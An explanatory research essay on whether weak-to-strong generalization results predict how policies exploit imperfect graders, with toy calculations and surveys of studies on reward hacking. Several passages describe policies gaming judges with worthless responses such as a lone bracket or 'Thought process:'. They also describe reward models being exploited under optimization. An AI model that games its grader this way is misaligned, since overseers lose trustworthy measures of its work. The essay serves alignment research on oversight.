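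Even a well-designed series of experiments could miss a threshold. Pan and colleagues' agents changed their behaviour abruptly at certain sizes, and the trend from smaller models wouldn't have predicted the change. Gao and colleagues found no difference between their two policy sizes, but Wang points out that they said this contradicted other internal findings.

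## Can results from one setup predict results in the other?

A strong model trained to imitate a weak supervisor's fixed labels can serve as a grader, so a developer can optimize a policy against this student instead of against the supervisor. In Wang's experiment, policies exploited the more discriminating judges less deeply. If that holds generally, a student that judges better than its supervisor should also be safer to optimize against, and a high PGR would be a good sign for policy search.

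### From weak labels to a better grader

Jan Leike, one of Burns's co-authors, argues for this pipeline in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. People compare pairs of outputs, with help from an AI assistant. The developer trains the most powerful model available on these comparisons to produce a reward model, then uses it to train agents. The plan works only if the reward model judges better than the people who labelled its data. It also benefits because judging is often easier than doing. Leike reports that the gap between what InstructGPT's raters could write and what they could evaluate was equivalent to using roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much pretraining computation.

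*Scalable oversight* means strengthening the supervisor, for example by letting people question an assistant or hear two models debate. Leike treats it as complementary to training on weak labels, because oversight improves the labels that people can give, and the strong model then generalizes to cases that even assisted people can't judge. Ansh wants researchers to treat the two as a single research direction. In one of Ansh's protocols, a rater asks the model to criticize both of its responses, then picks the better one and says how confident they are. A reward model learns only from the confident choices. The commenter who expected no weak-to-strong method to pass Ansh's red-team test thinks some scalable oversight methods would.

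Leike also identifies the main gap in the argument, which is that "we haven't studied yet" how well a reward model trained this way withstands optimization. Burns and colleagues recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on reward modelling with plain fine-tuning, so the student might not be a much better grader than its supervisor. When nobody can check the student's verdicts, developers have to trust how it generalizes. Leike would rather avoid relying on that trust, because a superhuman model could probably tell when its developers were relying on it.

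Another of his proposals avoids part of the problem by having the developer train the policy some other way and use the student only to evaluate the finished model. The policy then can't adapt to the student's errors unless the developer starts choosing between models by the student's scores.

### A better grader in the three-class example

In the earlier example, 30% of the starting policy's outputs were correct, 69% were wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% were wrong but plausible. The weak supervisor scored them 0.9, 0.1 and 1.0. Suppose a student trained on its labels scores them 0.98, 0.02 and 1.0. A student that copied the labels exactly would have scored the first two groups 0.9 and 0.1, but a method like the confidence loss can push a student's scores closer to 0 or 1. Such a method wouldn't correct the scores of the plausible wrong outputs, because the supervisor accepted all of them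 and the student learned to do the same.

The student's labels are right 97% of the time and the supervisor's 89%. With a perfect labeller as the ceiling, the PGR is about 73%. The table shows the policy's accuracy after a developer fully optimizes it against the student, the supervisor and, for comparison, two invented graders.

| Grader (scores for correct, ordinary wrong, plausible wrong) | Accuracy as a labeller | Policy at $\beta$ = 0.1 | Policy at $\beta$ = 0.02 | Policy at $\beta$ = 0.002 |
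|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (0.90, 0.10, 1.00) | 89% | 92% | 17% | almost 0% |
| Student (0.98, 0.02, 1.00) | 97% | 96% | 92% | 0.1% |
| Corrected student (0.98, 0.02, 0.97) | 97% | 97% | 98% | almost 100% |
| Hesitant grader (0.60, 0.40, 0.55) | 60% | 75% | 99.7% | almost 100% |

At $\beta$ = 0.02, replacing the supervisor with its student raises the policy's accuracy from 17% to 92%, just as the pipeline's proponents would hope. But plausible wrong outputs still score 0.02 higher than correct ones. The odds of a plausible wrong output against a correct one are

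$$\frac{0.01}{0.30}\times e^{0.02/\beta}$$

which is about 0.09 at $\beta$ = 0.02 and about 730 at $\beta$ = 0.002. The two become equally common at $\beta \approx 0.006$. With the weak supervisor this happened at 0.029, so the developer can optimize five times harder before the same failure arrives.

The corrected student gives 1% of the outputs a slightly lower score. This changes its accuracy as a labeller by only 0.03 percentage points, but it prevents the failure because correct outputs now have the highest score. The hesitant grader would be a poor source of labels, but it also ranks correct outputs first, so strong optimization against it works almost perfectly. A more accurate grader can therefore delay the failure, but whether the failure happens at all depends on which outputs score highest.

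For best-of-n, using the student as the grader doesn't even delay the fall in accuracy, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores and the student puts the three classes in the same order as the supervisor did. The chosen output is correct if the sample contains no plausible wrong output and at least one correct one, so the accuracy with either grader is $0.99^n - 0.69^n$. It peaks at 88% when n = 10 and falls to about 5% when n = 300. The student's PGR of 73% therefore gives this developer no improvement in best-of-n accuracy. AUC, the measure Wang used, also depends only on order, so it is 98.6% for both graders and would not have revealed a difference between them.

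### Experiments with parts of the pipeline

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the pipeline's second half in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained evaluators on competition mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3, then used the evaluators to score attempts at problems of levels 4 and 5. For these harder problems, the training data contained only the questions. The table shows the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter policies on 500 test problems after several kinds of training, including PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

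| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy problems only | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then repeated DPO on easy questions | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Then repeated DPO on all questions | 49.6% | 10.7% |
| Then PPO on all questions | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The best policies solved 34.0% of all the problems, slightly more than an earlier model trained with supervision at every level (33.0%). But nearly all of the gain came on easy problems, and the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones was only about three problems out of roughly 260. Selection without training gave a clearer benefit. On interview-level programming tasks, using an evaluator trained on introductory tasks to pick the best of 16 programs raised a 34-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 14.5% to 25.8%.

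When the evaluator alone scored the hard questions, PPO did well, but repeated DPO made the policy worse on them than before. The same grader therefore seemed to help or harm depending on the algorithm, although the difference is only about 14 hard questions.

Sun and colleagues trained their grader on reliable labels for easy problems, so their results don't show that a grader trained on weak labels would hold up. They also chose when to stop each run by checking accuracy against the correct answers on problems from all five levels, so they would have missed any later drop in accuracy.

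Later work has used weak labels, but mostly tested the student on existing data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on preferences from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They then tested each student on datasets that covered the same broad quality, such as harmlessness, but came from different sources. One student beat its supervisor by 1.5 points on the dataset it had trained on, and by only 0.5 on another. A student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,538% on its own dataset and did 0.4 points worse than its supervisor elsewhere. (A PGR that high means the supervisor was already almost level with the ceiling, so the formula divided by a very small number.)

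Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on weak labels replaces the pretrained model's general features with features specific to one dataset. They added a penalty for moving the model's internal representations too far from their original values, which usually improved transfer. In one setting, the penalty raised the student's lead over its supervisor on a new dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points, but another student still did 2.6 points worse than its supervisor even with the penalty. These results are discouraging for the pipeline because a change of dataset is a fairly easy test. The new responses were not selected for their ability to fool the student, as they would be in policy search.

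*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation and policy optimization more directly. A weak model chose between pairs of responses. In one arm, a strong model learned to imitate the chosen responses. In the other, a reward model learned the weak model's preferences, and a strong policy trained against it with PPO. The study then tested whether each strong model gave the human-preferred response in a labelled pair a higher probability per token. This measures how a model ranks existing responses, and a policy could rank these well but still write responses that exploit its reward model.

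Their theoretical bound has the same limitation. With errors measured as squared distances from the true reward, they show that

$$\text{strong error} \le \big(\sqrt{\text{weak error}} + \sqrt{\text{misfit}}\big)^2$$

where all three quantities are averages over responses that the *weak* policy would write. With a weak error of 0.10 and a misfit of 0.04, the strong model's error is at most about 0.27. The formula doesn't cover the responses of a strong policy that has moved somewhere else. Osooli and colleagues also measured how often the strong model's errors were confident ones on pairs where the weak model was unsure, and found that the variance of the strong model's scores was the best indicator of this. They call such errors "blind-spot deception", but the measure involves only confidence and doesn't require any intent to deceive.

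In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model gives the strong model advice instead of grading its answers. Criticism from a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 60 competition problems from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. To train the strong model, Jin and colleagues kept a criticism only if the revised answer was correct. Selecting the training data therefore required the true answers, so it is unclear how the method would work where only the weak model's judgment is available.

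### Accuracy and the speed of learning

In the three-class example, the hesitant grader did worst at $\beta$ = 0.1 despite its perfect ranking, because its scores were too close together to outweigh the KL penalty. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study a related effect on the speed of training. They define accuracy as the share of output pairs that a grader ranks correctly, and *reward variance* as the variance of its scores over the outputs a policy currently writes. For two outputs $y$ and $y'$ sampled independently for the same prompt,

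$$\mathrm{Var}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

so the variance is large when the grader clearly separates the policy's likely outputs. On the starting outputs in the example, it is about 0.20 for the student and 0.008 for the hesitant grader.

Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training however accurate the grader is. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the bound by ten. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every output, that a perfectly accurate grader can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true score than one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. The inaccurate grader in this proof gives a very high score to one good output, which the policy quickly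 learns to produce.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against six graders and used a larger reward model's score as the true score. Five graders were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. The sixth ranked every response correctly but gave different responses similar scores. The table shows three of the first five graders, and the sixth is in the last row.

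| Share of the grader's training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the dataset | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Perfect ranking, scores close together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

After one pass through the prompts, the rise in the true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation depends partly on the unusual sixth grader, and Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy isn't harmful in general. But graders that were accurate on the dataset and inaccurate on the policy's responses tended to cause reward hacking. A developer who chose a grader by its accuracy on fixed examples could easily have chosen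 one of these.

The grader's accuracy still affects the final result of training. Under the imperfect graders, the true score levelled off sooner than under the true reward and could eventually fall. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate grader is always the best choice in best-of-n, where speed is irrelevant.

They also found that no grader was best for every policy. Of four public reward models, the one with the lowest score on a standard benchmark (65.4, against 90.9 for the highest) had the largest reward variance for every policy they tried. Policies quickly raised the score it gave them, but their true scores didn't rise to match. This is a problem for using PGR as a forecast, because a student has one PGR on a given test set, whatever policy later trains against it. Liu and colleagues' judges fit the same pattern. They agreed with the reference model about equally well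 on fixed examples but had very different effects in training.

A grader can also become less useful during a run. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed grader's scores can bunch together as the policy improves, until it barely distinguishes one response from another. Every five training steps, the method has a language model inspect the policy's recent responses and propose changes to the grader. Three LLM judges rated the resulting policies best on writing and role-play. A test of the grader's accuracy before training would therefore describe only the first of the graders these policies trained against.

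### Forecasting which loophole a policy will find

Overall accuracy is a poor guide, but more specific measurements taken before training can be informative. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of worthless response that some judges accept as correct answers to mathematics problems, such as a lone opening bracket, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be right.

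They measured how often the judge accepted each pattern and how often the starting policy produced it, then multiplied the two rates to get the pattern's *exposure*. With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that makes up 3% of responses and is accepted 61% of the time is rewarded about 4.7 times per step. One that makes up 0.8% and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.8 times. The first should become common sooner, even though the judge is more likely to wrongly accept the second when it appears.

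The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely produced such responses on its own. Only 19 of about 175,000 responses fit any of the patterns, which was far too few for a test. So Lyu and colleagues added the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning, at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% each, and rotated the rates so that a pattern was common in some runs and rare in others. They then trained the policy against seven judges with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

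The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to increase sharply was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's rate of production alone identified it in 2. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions, and exposure was correct in all six.

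The forecasts also had some misses:

- One judge that they had held out for testing should have been exploited, judging by its exposure, and wasn't.
- In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule and predicted which would replace it. They were right in three.
- In three of the four two-pattern runs where the less accepted pattern won at first, the other had taken over by step 300, although its exposure had been low at the start.

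The later takeovers resemble the three-class example. GRPO reinforces a response only if its reward is above the average for its prompt. Once one pattern dominates, that average is close to the pattern's acceptance rate, so only something the judge accepts more often can become more common. In the example, correct outputs first replace the ordinary mistakes, and plausible wrong outputs then replace the correct ones. Initial exposure predicts little about this second stage, which depends on which of the surviving outputs the judge accepts most often.

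Accuracy on ordinary answers would have misled a developer here. One judge, made by fine-tuning another for verification, was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. When the judge rejects most of a policy's honest attempts, a trick that it accepts may be the only rewarded response in its group, and GRPO then reinforces that trick about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy problems. Tasks that a weak supervisor can't do well may not be hard for the strong model, but when they are, this effect would add to the risk of exploitation.

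This is good evidence that measurements on fixed examples can predict something about policy search, if they cover the judge's particular errors and the policy's actual tendencies. But the case was favourable, because the judges could compare each response with the correct answer. The researchers also knew the patterns already, having planted them, whereas a developer can't calculate the exposure of a loophole that nobody has thought of.

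### From exploitation back to imitation

Optimizing a policy against a weak supervisor could in turn reveal errors that a student would learn from the supervisor's labels. An exploit that works repeatedly depends on a systematic error, and systematic errors are the kind students learn. A developer could therefore train a policy against the supervisor for a while, see what the policy exploits, and remove or relabel the affected examples before training a student.

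However, the amount of damage in policy search predicts the amount in imitation poorly. For instance, two supervisors might make different mistakes on the starting outputs from the example. Supervisor A errs only by scoring the plausible wrong outputs above the correct ones. Supervisor B accepts no wrong outputs but rejects a third of the correct ones because they use a method it doesn't recognize.

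| | Correct labels | Policy after strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 99% | Almost always wrong |
| Supervisor B | 90% | Almost always right |

A student that copies supervisor A loses one percentage point of accuracy, while a student that copies supervisor B loses ten. The policy trained against B uses the methods that B recognizes, as long as each problem can be solved that way. Rare false positives are therefore a serious problem for policy search but a minor one for imitation, while common false negatives mainly harm imitation. The ranking reversed in practice for Lyu and colleagues' two related judges, where the better labeller was easier to exploit.

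### A comparison that would settle more

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that differ in their models, tasks and supervisors as well as their training methods. A better experiment would use one weak supervisor, one strong model and one set of problems with known answers, which the researchers keep for the final scoring. They would train the strong model in four ways:

1. Imitate answers that the supervisor wrote.
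2. Use DPO on pairs of the strong model's answers that the supervisor has compared.
3. Sample n answers and keep the one the supervisor scores highest.
4. Use reinforcement learning against the supervisor's scores.

The strong model writes answers in all four cases, so the accuracies are comparable. The researchers would record the supervisor's score, the true accuracy and the KL distance throughout, but would not use the true answers to decide when to stop. They would also repeat each method with correct judgments, as Zhou did for DPO and Wang did for reinforcement learning, to check that the model could have learned the task.

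If the two setups pose the same problem, answers that get the same score from the supervisor should be about equally accurate whichever method produced them, and their mistakes should be of similar kinds. If the setups fail differently, reinforcement learning should produce mistakes that the supervisor accepts and that almost never appear under imitation, even among answers with the same score.

One supervisor would be enough to compare the methods, but testing whether PGR predicts exploitation would take perhaps ten, with different kinds of errors. Researchers would train a student on each supervisor's verdicts, measure the student's PGR, and then optimize a policy against the student. If the students with the highest PGR also allowed the most optimization before true accuracy fell, that would support the pipeline, whose proponents currently lack such evidence.

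Researchers have run parts of this comparison, though it's unclear whether anyone has run all of it. Sun and colleagues come close to the full comparison in their methods, and Osooli and colleagues come close in their supervision. Other work covers the DPO arm separately. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) builds on a finding by Tao and Li that preferences from a weak model sometimes train a strong one as well as human preferences do.

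*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* compares two ways of optimizing against the same flawed graders in a word game based on Codenames. The player gives a clue, and the true score is the number of good words that a fixed guesser picks before it picks a bad one. One grader ignored two of the four bad words. Reinforcement learning reached a score of 4.22 from this grader and a true score of 2.78. Choosing the best of eight random clues reached almost the same score from the grader, 4.16, but a true score of only 2.16. With a flawless grader, the true scores were 3.29 for reinforcement learning and 3.09 for best-of-eight. The flawed grader therefore reduced the two methods' true scores by quite different amounts, even though it scored them almost equally, contrary to what Gao and colleagues' curves would suggest. The researchers aren't sure why, but suspect that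 best-of-eight better exploited noise in the guesser's measure of word similarity.

| Study | Who judges | Methods | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | An evaluator trained on reliable labels for easier problems | Best-of-n, DPO, reinforcement learning | Correct answers |
| Osooli and colleagues | A weak model | Imitation of chosen responses, reinforcement learning | Human preferences between existing responses |
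| *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* | A program with known flaws | Best-of-n, reinforcement learning | True game score |

Extending Osooli and colleagues' design may be the quickest way to fill the gap. It already has a weak model's labels, an imitation arm and a reinforcement-learning arm. It would still need DPO and best-of-n, and a task such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers the trained models write.
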